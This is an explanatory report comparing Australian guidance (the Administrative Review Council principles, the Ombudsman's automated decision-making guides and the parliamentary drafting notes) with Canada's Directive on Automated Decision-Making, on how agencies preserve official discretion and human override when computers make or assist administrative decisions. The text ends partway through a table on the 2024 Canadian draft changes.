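# Official Guidance on Keeping Human Discretion in Automated Government Decisions: Australia and Canada

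## Discretion, automated systems and the three instruments

Government agencies use computer systems to make decisions, or to help officials make them, such as whether a veteran qualifies for a pension, how much family benefit a household receives, or whether a traveller may enter the country. The laws behind these decisions often give officials discretion. A program that applies fixed rules leaves no room for discretion, so an agency that installs one can lose it without anyone deciding to give it up.

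Australia and Canada were early to write instructions for agencies on this problem. The oldest instructions are 27 best practice principles from 2004, written by the Administrative Review Council, which advised the Australian government on administrative law. A better practice guide for Australian federal agencies developed from these principles, with editions in 2007, 2019 and 2025. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against those agencies, is now responsible for it. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019.

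### How a program removes discretion

Suppose a statute provides that the head of a welfare agency "may" cancel a benefit if the recipient has not returned a review form within 14 days. Two people miss the deadline, one after ignoring three reminders and the other while in hospital. Both meet the statute's condition, so the official has the power to cancel both benefits. But the word "may" also gives the official discretion, which is the choice of whether to use that power. The official has to look at each case before deciding, and can leave the second person's benefit alone.

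Now the agency writes a program that cancels if 14 days have passed and there is no form on file. The program checks the condition correctly but omits the second step, deciding whether to cancel. In practice the agency has turned "may" into "must", which is a change for the legislature to make. Adding an exception for anyone with a hospital admission does not really repair this, because it does nothing for someone whose reminders went to an old address or whose carer died that week. The programmers could write rules for those cases too, once they knew about them, but discretion is there for the cases that nobody listed beforehand.

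The word "may" is the easiest sign of discretion to spot. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025) lists others: a range of options to choose between, a broad standard such as "fit and proper person" or "public interest", and a requirement that the official reach a "state of satisfaction" before acting. In such decisions the facts alone do not settle the result, because the official also decides how much weight each fact deserves. The *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal bills, gives more ordinary examples, including whether a person has made reasonable efforts or has appropriate qualifications. Both questions call for judgement and count as discretion, though a programmer could easily take either for a plain question of fact.

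Administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers, forbids an official who has discretion from applying a fixed rule without considering whether the individual case calls for a different result. Lawyers call this fettering discretion. An agency may have a policy and follow it in ordinary cases, so long as its officials remain willing to depart from it. A cancellation made without considering the individual case can be unlawful even if a careful official would also have cancelled. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel describes the automated version as "inflexibly applying predetermined criteria", and warns agencies that the Senate committees reviewing legislation will look for it.

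### Deciding, recommending and supplying facts

An automated system, as both Australian offices use the term, is a computer system that carries out part or all of the process leading to an administrative decision. In the benefit example, the system can *decide* by cancelling the payment and sending the letter itself. It can *recommend* by putting "cancel" on an official's screen for the official to accept or reject. Or it can *supply facts* by reporting only that no form has arrived, or by gathering other material (a summary of the file, a note on the law), for an official who then works out what to do.

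All three were already familiar in 2004, when the Administrative Review Council took stock of the systems Australian agencies were running or planning. *Automated assistance to administrative decision-making* (McMillan, 2007), a speech by John McMillan, then Commonwealth Ombudsman, lists some of them, including systems to determine a person's rate of welfare payment, rank defence officers eligible for promotion, and provide evidence for possible prosecutions under fisheries law. The Council wrote about "expert systems", meaning rules-based programs that apply conditions people have written in advance. None of these uses needed artificial intelligence, and the benefit program above is about as simple as an expert system can be. The newer texts also cover systems that learn patterns from data.

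Discretion is most obviously at risk when the computer decides, but it is also at risk in the other two cases. Drawing on complaints to his office, McMillan reported that officers tend to believe what a system shows. If the record shows no correspondence from a person, they often trust it, even when the cause is a data entry error. In the benefit example, the form might have arrived on time but been attached to the wrong file by a clerk. An official who trusted the record would then exercise full discretion, perhaps conscientiously, over a default that never happened.

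Canadian officials classify automation differently, as full or partial. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that partial automation includes any system that contributes to a decision, even one that only gives an officer information during the process. The Directive covers both kinds, so a department cannot avoid it by having an officer sign at the end.

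### From the 27 principles to the Ombudsman's guide

The Council took up the subject because Australian agencies were automating fast. They were doing so because they employed thousands of staff across the country to apply very complex legislation, and were expected to apply it accurately and consistently. McMillan's best example was the claims system at the Department of Veterans' Affairs, which led officials through more than 2,000 pages of legislation and 9,700 rules. The department estimated that 30 per cent fewer officers were deciding 30 per cent more claims, which works out at about 86 per cent more claims per officer, and that each decision took 60 per cent less time. These are the department's own figures, but they explain why neither the Council nor the Ombudsman ever proposed doing without such systems.

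The Council wanted the programs to respect the same law as the officials. According to *Computer says no* (2017), an article in *The Judicial Review*, the Council examined which kinds of decision suit automation and how agencies can avoid errors or deal with them afterwards. In Report No. 46 to the Attorney-General, it turned five values of public law (lawfulness, procedural fairness, rationality, transparency and efficiency) into the 27 principles. It thought that systems that make decisions, rather than help someone make them, are generally suitable only for the non-discretionary parts.

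The principles were written mainly for lawyers and policy people, while the guide of February 2007 was meant to reach the people who build systems. Four bodies prepared it: the Ombudsman, the National Audit Office, the Privacy Commissioner and the Australian Government Information Management Office. *Computer says no* credits it to the last of these alone. In all, 24 agencies contributed, including those that only gave advice. The guide went well beyond administrative law to cover project governance, maintenance and audit trails, and it included a checklist of 120 questions.

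Later editions kept that practical character. The 2019 edition, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making*, traces its origins to the 2007 working group and through it to the Council's 27 principles, and the 2025 edition does so in nearly the same words. The 2019 title dropped "assistance" from the 2007 wording, "automated assistance in administrative decision-making". For the 2025 update, the Ombudsman worked with the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which oversees privacy law, and the Attorney-General's Department. They drew on their experience of overseeing digital programs since 2007 and added material on artificial intelligence. The guide is for agencies that buy a system as well as those that build one, since hiring a contractor does not relieve an agency of its responsibilities.

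### The Canadian Directive

Canada addressed the subject later and chose a firmer kind of text. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that sets management rules for the federal government, and its staff, the Secretariat, drafted the Directive between October 2017 and March 2019. Over 100 people, including staff from the immigration department and the border agency, joined the first workshop with departments in January 2018, according to the timeline in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Directive was launched on 4 March 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) states that it took effect on 1 April 2019 and that departments had a year to comply.

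Canada's stated purpose is close to Australia's. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a wiki page for officials, says the aim is to keep automated decisions in line with the basic principles of administrative law, including legality, procedural fairness, transparency and accountability. Fettering would come under legality. The method is quite different. Before a system goes into use, the department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), a scored questionnaire. The score sets the system's impact level, from I to IV, which determines the safeguards, including how much a human has to do. The person responsible is a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program.

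The Secretariat has revised the text three times. In April 2021, it made changes in response to stakeholder comments. In April 2023, it widened the scope and added measures on bias testing, peer review and the explanations that people receive. The June 2025 amendments covered transparency, testing and monitoring, and the accountability of senior officials. The Secretariat originally planned to review the text every six months, but by the 2023 edition the interval was two years.

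The Directive covers a system only if it replaces or assists human judgement, so it does not cover a program that applies a plain legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. It does cover the benefit program described above, because the official was supposed to exercise judgement. But if the department's staff have misread "may cancel" as "must cancel", they will see a simple legal rule, conclude that the Directive does not apply, and never do the assessment that might have exposed the mistake.

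### Advice in Australia, internal rules in Canada

Neither Australian text is binding in itself. The Council could only recommend. The Australian Government Architecture's *Automated decision-making*, an entry in a government collection of digital guidance, says federal bodies are "encouraged to apply" the guide to digital investments that involve automated decisions. The Ombudsman writes "must" in many places in the guide, usually where a law already imposes the duty. An agency that skips the checklist breaks no rule in the guide, but fettering a discretion is unlawful even if the agency has never read it.

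The Office of Parliamentary Counsel gives somewhat firmer guidance. It tells agencies that they need express authority in a statute before a system can make a decision under legislation by itself, and that the statute must identify, by position or title, someone who is ultimately responsible. It also says agencies should seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a provision that would automate discretion. The office says its notes are not official policy either.

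The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, by contrast, is binding policy. The Treasury Board issued it under section 7 of the Financial Administration Act. Under the 2023 text, a department that does not comply faces any measure that the Act allows and the Treasury Board considers appropriate. A separate compliance framework sets out consequences for institutions and individuals. The Office of the Chief Information Officer, part of the Secretariat, oversees compliance, according to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

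All of this happens inside government, and the section on consequences gives no remedy to the person whose application failed. Departments must tell people how to challenge a decision, but the challenge goes through existing appeal or court procedures. Departments can ask for an exception to a particular requirement. The request needs a written rationale and the approval of two senior officials in the department, and then goes to the government-wide Enterprise Architecture Review Board.

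The Directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. The most important exclusion is probably the Canada Revenue Agency, the tax authority, whose founding statute exempts it. Invest in Canada Hub, which promotes foreign investment, is exempt for the same reason. The Directive covers the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces, which are not a "department" in the statutory sense. It also excludes the seven Agents of Parliament, who include the Auditor General, the Chief Electoral Officer and the Privacy Commissioner. It excludes national security systems in every department, though the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asks departments to follow as much of the Directive as secrecy permits. Systems that a department developed or bought before April 2020 are exempt until they are significantly modified.

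An excluded agency can sign an agreement to adopt the requirements. If it doesn't, it may have little other guidance. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Public Decision-making*, a survey by Canadian lawyers, found few public rules or guidelines written specifically for administrative decision-makers who use AI.

### Requirements and practice

Even a binding rule that officials must be able to intervene does not prove that officials at a given agency do so. Evidence of what they do comes from several sources, each with its own bias.

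Agencies' own publications are the easiest sources to get. Canadian departments post their AIAs on a public portal. In Australia the main source is agency websites. The law firm Holding Redlich, writing about a report on what those sites contain, notes that a royal commission has urged agencies to publish more. The commission examined Robodebt, a scheme that used automation to raise welfare debts. These disclosures are hard to interpret because agencies are describing their own systems. A lack of disclosure is even harder to interpret, because the agency may have no system, one that falls outside the rules, or one that it should have disclosed.

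Official investigations go deeper, since an ombudsman or a royal commission can demand internal documents and question the people involved. They tend to start where something has already gone wrong, so they can show how discretion disappears but are poor evidence of how often it does. Immigration files and court cases come closest to showing how a single decision was made, including what the computer produced and what the officer saw and wrote down. But only some applicants obtain their file, and fewer go to court. The judge's task there is to decide whether the decision was lawful, which is a different question from whether the department followed the Directive.

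## Which decisions the instruments let a computer make

The Australian texts sort decisions by whether the law gives the official discretion, and where it does, they tell agencies to be very wary of letting a computer decide. The Canadian Directive sorts decisions by how much they could affect the person. The two tests give the same result for many decisions, but they can give opposite results for decisions that call for judgement but have little effect on the person.

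### The four principles of 2004

The Administrative Review Council devoted the first four of its 27 principles to discretion. Principle 1, as quoted in *Computer says no*, is that expert systems that make decisions themselves "would generally be suitable only for decisions involving non-discretionary elements". Principle 2 is, without the qualifier "generally", that expert systems should not automate the exercise of discretion. So if a statute grants a pension to anyone over 67 with ten years' residence, a program can make the whole decision. If the agency "may" waive the residence rule, the program can still check the age and count the years, but an official has to decide whether to waive it.

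In Principle 3, the Council accepted expert systems as a tool to assist an official exercising discretion, provided that the designers keep the system from fettering the official "by recommending or guiding the decision-maker to a particular outcome". Principle 4 adds that any information the system supplies for this purpose must accurately reflect the relevant government law and policy.

In Principle 3, the Council named recommending an outcome as one way a system can fetter an official's discretion, even though an official who sees "refuse" on the screen is formally free to choose something else. The principle can be read in two ways. Either a system must never recommend an outcome where the official has discretion, or it may do so as long as the official remains free in practice to disagree. The first reading fits better with what McMillan heard in complaints, that officers tend to believe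 what a system shows them. The second fits better with the 2019 and 2025 guides, which both list recommending a decision among the ordinary uses of an automated system.

The Council thought that applying legislation could be difficult even where no discretion was involved. It listed four places where someone can make a mistake: the spread of relevant provisions across one or more statutes, the way conditions and exceptions combine, terms that are hard to interpret, and the exercise of discretion. The principles keep decision-making systems away from only the last. If a programmer reads "and" as "or" in a plain rule's list of conditions, the program will repeat the mistake in every case. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel lists a large volume of inaccurate decisions in a short time among the risks of automation.

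The Council found the software useful and wanted people to keep ultimate control and responsibility. The headline of one press report, CIO's *Government review finds humans better experts than software*, went further than that. According to CIO, most federal agencies already used some kind of rules-based program, and the heaviest users were those with the most transactions, such as the tax office and Centrelink, which pays welfare benefits.

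### The 2007 and 2019 guides

The Commonwealth Ombudsman was a member of the Council by virtue of his office, as McMillan explained at the launch of the 2007 guide. Unsurprisingly, the guide kept to the Council's position, though mostly by assumption. In *Computer says no*, the barrister Dominique Hogan-Doran notes that the working group assumed people would make the discretionary decisions and dealt with the subject only at a high level. The group advised allowing human discretion "where relevant", taking care that the system does not fetter it, and supporting the official by breaking down the factors to consider, linking to guidance and requiring a record of reasons.

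The working group mainly had rules engines in mind. A rules engine stores rules taken from legislation, policy and procedure, shows the user questions on a screen, and applies the rules to reach a conclusion. Each answer determines which question comes next. This saves an official from reading provisions that cannot apply, which the 2019 guide calls "closing off irrelevant paths". But in a discretionary decision, working out what is relevant can be part of the official's job. Hogan-Doran warns that the technology may shape how the official sees the case. If the system fails to raise a relevant point, the official who signs the decision has still failed to consider it, and a court can treat that as a flaw in the decision. If the agency programs an outcome that it should have left to a person, a court may find that nobody exercised the discretion, or that the outcome was prejudged.

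In the 2019 edition, the Commonwealth Ombudsman discussed discretion at much greater length and with noticeably less certainty. The Ombudsman described the Council's view as one held "at that time" and added that the courts had not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally. The Ombudsman left open whether an agency could automate a discretion if the program only ever used it in the person's favour. Also left open was how far an agency could go if it told people beforehand what it was about to decide and what counted against them, let them respond, and offered them a human decision-maker. The guidance told agencies to pay "particular attention" to steps involving judgement and to consider consulting an expert in administrative law.

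The 2019 edition was firmer on tools that support an official, and its guidance on them is the most practical version of Principle 3 in any edition. Under it, agencies should take care that the system does not constrain the official's discretion or cause the official to overlook something the statute makes relevant. When the official reaches a question of judgement, the system should display an express notice and let the official record their reasoning, so that a later reviewer can see where in the process someone used judgement and why.

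### The 2025 edition

An agency has to identify where the law gives it discretion before it can keep that discretion out of automated decisions. The 2025 edition keeps the four signs of discretion from 2019, all of which could appear in a single sentence of a licensing statute: "If the Secretary is satisfied that the applicant is a fit and proper person, the Secretary may grant the licence, refuse it, or grant it with conditions." In 2019 the Ombudsman wrote that discretion "will generally exist" in provisions like these. The 2025 edition changes this to "may exist", so the signs help an agency find possible discretion but do not confirm it.

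For that reason, the Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies to map the decision path, note any step that involves judgement or discretion, and seek legal advice on whether automating those steps would be lawful and appropriate. In the licence example, the first steps might be to check whether the form is complete, whether the applicant has paid the fee, and whether the police record shows a conviction. A computer can do all of these. The official then has to decide how much the conviction matters in judging whether the applicant is fit and proper, and whether to grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions.

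The Ombudsman's central instruction is that agencies should avoid automating discretions until they have sought independent external legal advice. This is stricter than the 2019 guidance, under which consulting a lawyer was only something to consider, but looser than Principle 2, which had no exception for agencies with a favourable legal opinion. The Ombudsman still acknowledges that the courts have given no definitive answer, but now treats the uncertainty as a reason to hold back. An explanation of the Council's caution has replaced the 2019 questions about favourable decisions and advance notice. The Council was cautious because automating discretion risks fettering it, producing irrational outcomes, and mishandling relevant and irrelevant considerations, any of which can make a decision invalid.

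The passage on supporting decision-makers keeps the three kinds of help from 2007, along with the advice that a system should permit human judgement only where it is relevant. This advice stops an official from inventing a discretion, for instance by waiving a fee that the statute fixes. But it can also prevent officials from using judgement where they should, because the people who write the rules decide where the official gets a choice. If they treated "appropriate qualifications" as a yes-or-no fact, the system will never prompt the official to consider what it means.

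The passage on managing the risks of discretion is now two short paragraphs. Agencies must preserve the legality and fairness of discretionary decisions when they automate a process "or any part of one", a phrase missing from the 2019 passage. They must also keep in close contact with experts in administrative law. The Ombudsman cut most of the practical instructions, including the warning about constraining the official and the instruction to show an on-screen notice when a question calls for judgement. The passage is now clearer about whether to automate, but it gives agencies less help with building a tool that leaves the official free to exercise discretion.

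The other large change concerns machine learning, the technique behind systems that learn patterns from data. The 2007 guide named expert systems, rules engines and decision-support tools. The 2019 edition mentioned machine learning but described the "key feature" of automated systems as their use of "pre-set logical parameters", which describes a learned model poorly. The 2025 edition drops that sentence and adopts a newer definition of AI from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. It also adds summaries for decision-makers to the list of uses and removes the example of guiding an official through the law while closing off paths.

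The update is incomplete. The section on legal authority still refers to "pre-programmed decision-making criteria", and the advice on discretion is the same for both kinds of system. Giving the same advice is reasonable for the mapping exercise, because the agency maps the steps in the statute, which do not depend on the software. But a rules-based program does not account for the benefit recipient in hospital because nobody wrote a rule for her. The output of a model trained on past cancellations might reflect her hospital stay, if enough old files recorded one, but it would be based on patterns in other people's cases. The guide does not resolve whether this counts as considering her case, and the agency cannot check by reading the rules, as it could with a rules engine.

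Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts legislation, has also changed its guidance on this point. In November 2025 it told agencies that the more human cognition a decision requires, the greater the risks of automating it. By March 2026 it had replaced this sliding scale with a division between decisions on objective criteria and decisions involving judgement, such as whether to grant a licence or begin an investigation. The division is easier to apply when drafting a bill, but drafters must now put decisions that require only a little judgement in one category or the other.

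### What the Directive covers

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's Directive starts from a much broader category, the administrative decision, which an authorised official makes under a statute or a Crown prerogative and which affects legal rights, privileges or interests. The Directive applies to any system that makes such a decision or a related assessment of a client. The Secretariat's guide on scope gives examples such as permits, admission to Canada, public service appointments, approval of new drugs, and the launch of an investigation into someone's conduct.

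Partial automation counts too, including a system that settles only an intermediate point before an officer makes the final decision. The Directive covers a system that estimates the probability that a transaction is fraudulent, and one that matches data from several sources to show to an officer. The guide's examples can be set side by side to show where the boundary runs:

| Task | Inside the Directive | Outside it |
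|---|---|---|
| Sorting applications | By complexity, using criteria that the machine defined | By rules in legislation that need no judgement, such as age and province of residence |
| Summarising | Client information, for an officer deciding eligibility | An unclassified news article, for colleagues |
| Chatbot | One that officers use to recommend a course of action | One that directs a client to government websites |
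| Handling forms | Reviewing a benefit application and recommending approval or denial | Checking that the client has filled in every mandatory field |

A simple rules-based program can be in scope if staff drew on their own experience and judgement to write the rules. A pilot is in scope once its output contributes to decisions about real clients, but a test on sample data is not.

Both countries consider whether the work involves judgement. In Australia, this is a reason to keep the computer from deciding, while in Canada it brings the system under the Directive, where the impact level determines the safeguards. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat describes the levels by how serious the effects are and how long they last, from reversible and brief at Level I to irreversible and perpetual at Level IV. The system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human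 must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

Oddly, a program that applies a clear statutory rule stays outside Canada's Directive even if the consequences are severe. A system that cut off a lifelong pension when a fixed statutory condition was met might never receive an impact level. The Australian Ombudsman's 2025 checklist does cover non-discretionary decisions. Under it, agencies should also give more scrutiny to decisions that could do significant harm to a person, and should have a plan ready for correcting errors. The 2019 edition limited this advice to decisions made by the system itself that could do significant and irreversible harm. The 2025 edition no longer requires the harm to be irreversible, and it includes decisions made with the system's assistance.

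### A camping refund in both countries

Suppose a statute says that a parks agency "may" refund a camping fee when a visitor cancels less than a week before arrival. The agency wants a program that pays the refund if the visitor uploads a medical certificate or if fire has closed the park, and refuses everyone else. The program would refuse a woman who cancels because her sister has died, since she has no medical certificate and the park is open.

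This program conflicts with the Australian texts, even though the sum is small. Principle 1 lets the computer check the cancellation date and confirm that the visitor paid, but Principle 2 requires an official to decide about the refund. The computer can display the woman's message next to the refund policy to help the official, but it should not display "refuse" on the strict reading of Principle 3.

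The 2019 edition left some room for a compromise in which the program pays the two easy kinds of refund and passes all other requests to an official. The program would then use the discretion only in the visitor's favour, a situation the Ombudsman had raised and left open. Under the 2025 edition, the agency should get independent outside legal advice before trying either design. That advice would probably cost as much as a good many refunds, but the agency cannot avoid the expense by refusing every request, because a blanket refusal would also fetter the discretion.

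If a Canadian department used the same program under the same statute, the Directive would apply, because the refund affects the visitor's interests and the program replaces an official's judgement with two grounds that the staff devised. The loss is small and the department can undo it by paying the $60, so the system would very likely be rated Level I, where it may refuse the refund without anyone looking at the request. At that level the Directive requires neither peer review nor advance notice that a computer will be involved.

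The department might catch this problem because it must consult its legal services from the concept stage of the project to make sure that the use of the system complies with the law. A lawyer who reads the word "may" ought to notice the problem and tell the designers to add an official. But the duty covers "applicable legal requirements" in general and does not mention discretion or fettering. It also requires consulting only the institution's own lawyers, whereas the Ombudsman asks for independent external advice on this specific question. If the department asks its lawyers mainly about privacy and the software contract, the program could go into use with every Level I safeguard in place and still unlawfully refuse the woman's refund.

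### Discretion or impact as the test

The best argument for the Australian test is that it follows the law. When a legislature writes "may", it has decided that someone should consider the individual case, and an agency has no authority to skip that step because the stakes are low. Small decisions arguably need the protection more, because agencies have the strongest reason to automate decisions they make in large numbers, and hardly anyone will go to court over $60. In a submission to the Robodebt inquiry, UNSW Allens Hub (2023), part of a university in Sydney, and its co-signatories argued that the drive to automate must not displace discretion. They thought that designers could build other requirements of administrative law into software, such as placing the burden of proof on the agency, using only relevant evidence and giving reasons.

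The main difficulty is separating discretion from fact-finding. An official who decides whether a medical certificate is genuine, or whether a jobseeker made reasonable efforts, is finding a fact and exercising judgement at once. The Ombudsman treats a requirement that an official be satisfied of something as a sign of discretion. But if a statute grants a concession when the Secretary "is satisfied" that a person is 67, the only question is the person's date of birth. An agency that takes the signs literally could automate very little, while one that takes them narrowly could let a program make all the findings and leave the official a choice in name only. For example, once the computer has labelled the bereaved woman's request "no valid reason", the official has little left to decide. *Computer says no* points out that an error in an automated intermediate step can invalidate the final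 decision even when a human made it.

Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, observes in *Information Law and Automated Governance* (2023) that a human decision-maker cannot check a decision against all past ones for consistency, and may act on whim without knowing it. The 2019 guide also lists cost and inconsistency among the drawbacks of broad discretions. These drawbacks are a fair reason to give officials better tools, and perhaps a reason for legislatures to grant less discretion. But if the statute already says "may", an agency that refuses every bereaved camper is still fettering its discretion, even though it treats them all consistently.

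Using impact as the test is practical because it puts the effort where people have most to lose. Combined with the Directive's broad scope, it also covers systems that an agency could easily overlook under the Australian principles. A fraud score shown to an officer is not itself a decision, so it passes Principle 1 and raises a question only under Principle 3, which the agency could miss. In Canada, the same score brings the system under the Directive, and the department has to assess how a wrong score could affect the client.

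But the impact level does not show whether the statute requires judgement. Some serious decisions are mechanical, and some trivial ones, like the camping refund, involve discretion. Staff could wrongly treat a Level I rating as permission to automate. When the Directive allows a decision "without direct human involvement", it means only that the Treasury Board does not require a human at that level. The statute may still require one, whatever the questionnaire score.

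## How an official can override or replace the computer's result

An official deciding a case may find that the computer has already produced a result. To override that result, the official sets it aside and replaces it with another. The official needs several things to do this, including a button on the screen, and an agency can easily provide some of them and forget the rest.

### What an override takes

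In the earlier example, the benefit recipient is in hospital and the program has found no review form after 14 days. An officer at the welfare agency thinks her payment should continue.

The officer needs a legal power to override the program's result. If the program has only recommended cancelling the payment, the officer already has that power, because the statute gives the agency a choice that nobody has made yet. If the program has cancelled the payment itself, the officer needs a power to replace an existing decision. This is harder, because an official who has used a statutory power and announced the result cannot always use it again just because the result was bad.

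The officer also needs authority within the agency. Statutes usually give a power to the head of the agency, who delegates it to staff in certain posts. Other staff have to pass the case to someone more senior. Even when an officer has the right delegation, a manager may have told the team to leave the computer's results alone.

The software can also prevent an officer from overriding the result, if the screen offers only "cancel" and "request more evidence" and has no "continue" option. An officer might get round this by entering a false date of receipt for the form. The payment would continue, but the file would wrongly show that the form had arrived, and the next official to open it would probably believe it.

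None of this helps if the officer doesn't know about the hospital, because someone who sees only "no form, 14 days, cancel" has no reason to disagree. Finally, the agency needs a record of what the program produced, who overrode it and why. The record protects the officer if anyone questions the decision later, and it is the agency's best chance of noticing that officers keep overriding the program for the same reason.

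### Override in the Australian guidance

In its 2004 principles, the Administrative Review Council wanted officials to have ultimate control, which assumes that they can reject the computer's result. The 2007 working group advised agencies to build systems that require officials to give reasons, which would form part of the record. But the Council's Principle 3, on fettering, is about systems that assist an official. It does not cover how an agency can undo a decision the computer has already made.

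The 2019 edition of the guide is more like a specification. It says the system should not constrain the official and should indicate when a question calls for judgement, and both instructions concern the controls on the screen. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also addressed the information an official needs in order to disagree with the system. It warned that fields filled in from old records could carry a mistake into the decision without any official examining it, and that the system could calculate something new about a person without the official being able to see how reliable it was. Under the guide, designers should identify the kinds of personal information likely to change or be wrong, and make the system prompt for an update before anyone decides. In the hospital case, a prompt to confirm the woman's contact details might lead an official to telephone and find out where she was.

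The Ombudsman pointed out that the agency could use the reasoning officials recorded in the system to explain the decision to the person affected, as well as for review. Agencies were also to open their programmed rules about discretion to internal and external review. This is a useful check, because an outsider might notice that the rules leave the official no way to depart from the result.

Under both the 2019 and 2025 editions, agencies should also assess their systems against Australia's AI Ethics Principles, which call for human oversight. Both editions summarise the OECD's principles too, which give "enabling human intervention where necessary" as an example of a safeguard. These commitments are more general, and an agency could satisfy either one in very different ways. For example, a manager who reads a monthly chart of cancellations is overseeing the system, but cannot help a particular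 woman in hospital unless somebody has the power to change her result.

In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman kept the requirement to record reasons and added that agencies must be able to document decisions accurately as well as explain them. In the 2019 edition, the Ombudsman said a computer's authority to decide would be "beyond doubt" only if legislation specifically provided for it. In the 2025 edition, the Ombudsman dropped that remark and told agencies to identify two authorities, one for the decision and one for automating it. The legislation that authorises automation is also the natural place to state whether an official may replace the computer's decision.

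### Treating the computer's decision as an official's

A computer cannot hold office, answer to a minister or defend a decision before a tribunal, so Australian drafters use a deeming clause, a provision under which one thing is legally treated as another. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel explains that a statute authorising automated decisions typically provides that the computer's decision "is taken to be made by" a named person. This is usually the minister or the head of the department or agency, but it can be the agency itself if it has its own legal personality. The drafter chooses based on who holds the power under the rest of the statute.

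If the welfare statute contains such a clause, the Secretary of the department has legally cancelled the woman's benefit, even if a program did it. The woman knows whose decision to challenge, and the department cannot reply that nobody made one. But the clause does not add any judgement to the decision, since the Secretary has never heard of her.

A deeming clause probably does not cure a fettered discretion either. In the November 2025 version of its note, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel said that the legislation will usually require whoever sets up the system to take reasonable steps to ensure that its decisions are ones a natural person could validly make. A program that cancels every benefit on the fifteenth day would appear to fail this standard, because an official who did the same would be fettering the discretion. A legislature could remove the problem by clearly authorising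 a fixed rule, but that would openly remove the discretion.

This is in tension with another passage in the same note, which said that if a system was to make decisions involving judgement, the agency might need standard procedures listing the circumstances in which the usual decision-maker "would always" decide one way. Such a list is a sensible way to find the easy cases, but it comes very close to fettering discretion, because someone must write the rule before seeing the cases for which it is wrong. The office had removed the passage by March 2026.

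### Substitution powers

A substitution power lets an official replace a decision that a computer has made. In November 2025 the Office of Parliamentary Counsel listed it as an expected safeguard in statutes that allow someone to arrange for automated decisions. The power would let that person substitute their own decision if satisfied that the computer's was "not the correct or preferable one".

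The words "correct" and "preferable" come from Australian administrative law. A decision is "correct" when the law allows only one answer, such as whether a person has turned 67. It is "preferable" when the law allows several answers and this one is best in the circumstances. A power to correct malfunctions would not help the woman in hospital, because her form was missing after 14 days and the program worked as its designers intended. Under the wider test, which includes both words, an official can accept this and still conclude that cancelling was the wrong choice.

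Under this test, a decision that pays someone too much is also incorrect, and the November wording does not limit replacement to decisions that help the person. An official could therefore use the power to turn a grant into a refusal. A legislature that finds this harsh can limit substitution to more favourable decisions. People could then rely on the computer's decision, but some mistaken grants would remain in place unless another part of the statute allowed the agency to correct them.

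In the November note, the power to substitute a decision belongs to the person who arranges for the system's use, and the office expected that to be someone senior, such as the minister or the Secretary. Legislation often forbids that person to delegate the power to set up the system, or limits delegation to senior staff. If a drafter applied the same restriction to substitution, the officer who learned about the hospital could not restore the payment, and the Secretary would have to consider it personally. That might work for a few cases a year but not for a program that cancels thousands of benefits, so the statute would need to let the Secretary delegate substitution separately.

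The office also told agencies to consider a time limit on making a substituted decision. A short limit gives everyone certainty, but a 28-day limit would not help someone who spent six weeks in hospital and opened her letters afterwards. Agencies were also told to think about whether the official has a duty to consider using the power, for instance when the person asks. Without that duty, the woman could write to the Secretary and get no answer, and she would find it hard to argue that the Secretary had broken the law.

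Substitution is itself a discretion, because it depends on an official being "satisfied" and is permitted rather than required. An agency that adopted a rule never to substitute, perhaps because changing the payment system by hand is slow, would be fettering the power meant to correct the program's rigidity.

It is less clear how substitution fits with merits review, in which a tribunal or another official decides the case afresh. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel asked agencies whether a person can seek merits review of the substituted decision, and the answer depends on each statute's wording. A person whose grant has become a refusal would want that review. So might someone who received a partial improvement, such as a payment restored from today when she thinks the agency also owes her for the six weeks she missed. If the statute allowed review only of the original decision, the agency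 could end her case by replacing that decision with a slightly better one.

The deeming clause complicates statutes that require the Secretary to personally review another official's decision. If the law treats the computer's decision as the Secretary's own, there is no other official, and the statute should explain who reviews what. The November note suggested that agencies might not automate the review of decisions at all, which would at least prevent one program from checking another.

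By March 2026 the Office of Parliamentary Counsel had cut most of this. The current version keeps the deeming clause and the questions about merits review, so it still assumes that statutes may contain substitution powers. But it no longer says that agencies should expect to include one, or what test should apply. It says only that automated decision provisions should have transparency requirements and safeguards, and that agencies can get the current requirements from the Attorney-General's Department. The office may have made the cuts to avoid duplicating a standard set of provisions that the department was drafting in November for other statutes to adopt. In the meantime, the public note doesn't tell agency officials that an override power was once the expected safeguard.

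### The Canadian Directive and the record of overrides

In Canada, an officer's power to replace the computer's result has to come from the statute that authorizes the decision. The Directive contains no such power and, as a management policy, could hardly create one. It can, however, require a department to build a system that lets the officer use the statutory power.

The 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat provided for overrides in rather loose terms. The responsible assistant deputy minister had to ensure that the system "allows for human intervention, when appropriate", as prescribed for its impact level. At the two lower levels, where a computer may decide without direct human involvement, a department could easily conclude that it did not need an override control. The text also provided for training to enable employees to review, explain and oversee the system,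 but prescribed none at Level I. It did not specify which employees were allowed to depart from a result.

The duty to keep records covered the system's decisions. A department could comply by logging the computer's output, without separately recording how often its officers rejected it. Someone could work out that number by comparing the log with the final decisions, if both were complete.

The Secretariat proposed to change this in the review that led to the June 2025 amendments. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft from November of that year, set the proposed wording beside the old. These are the changes that bear on override:

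| Subject | 2023 text | November 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the system's output | Its decisions | Its decisions and assessments |
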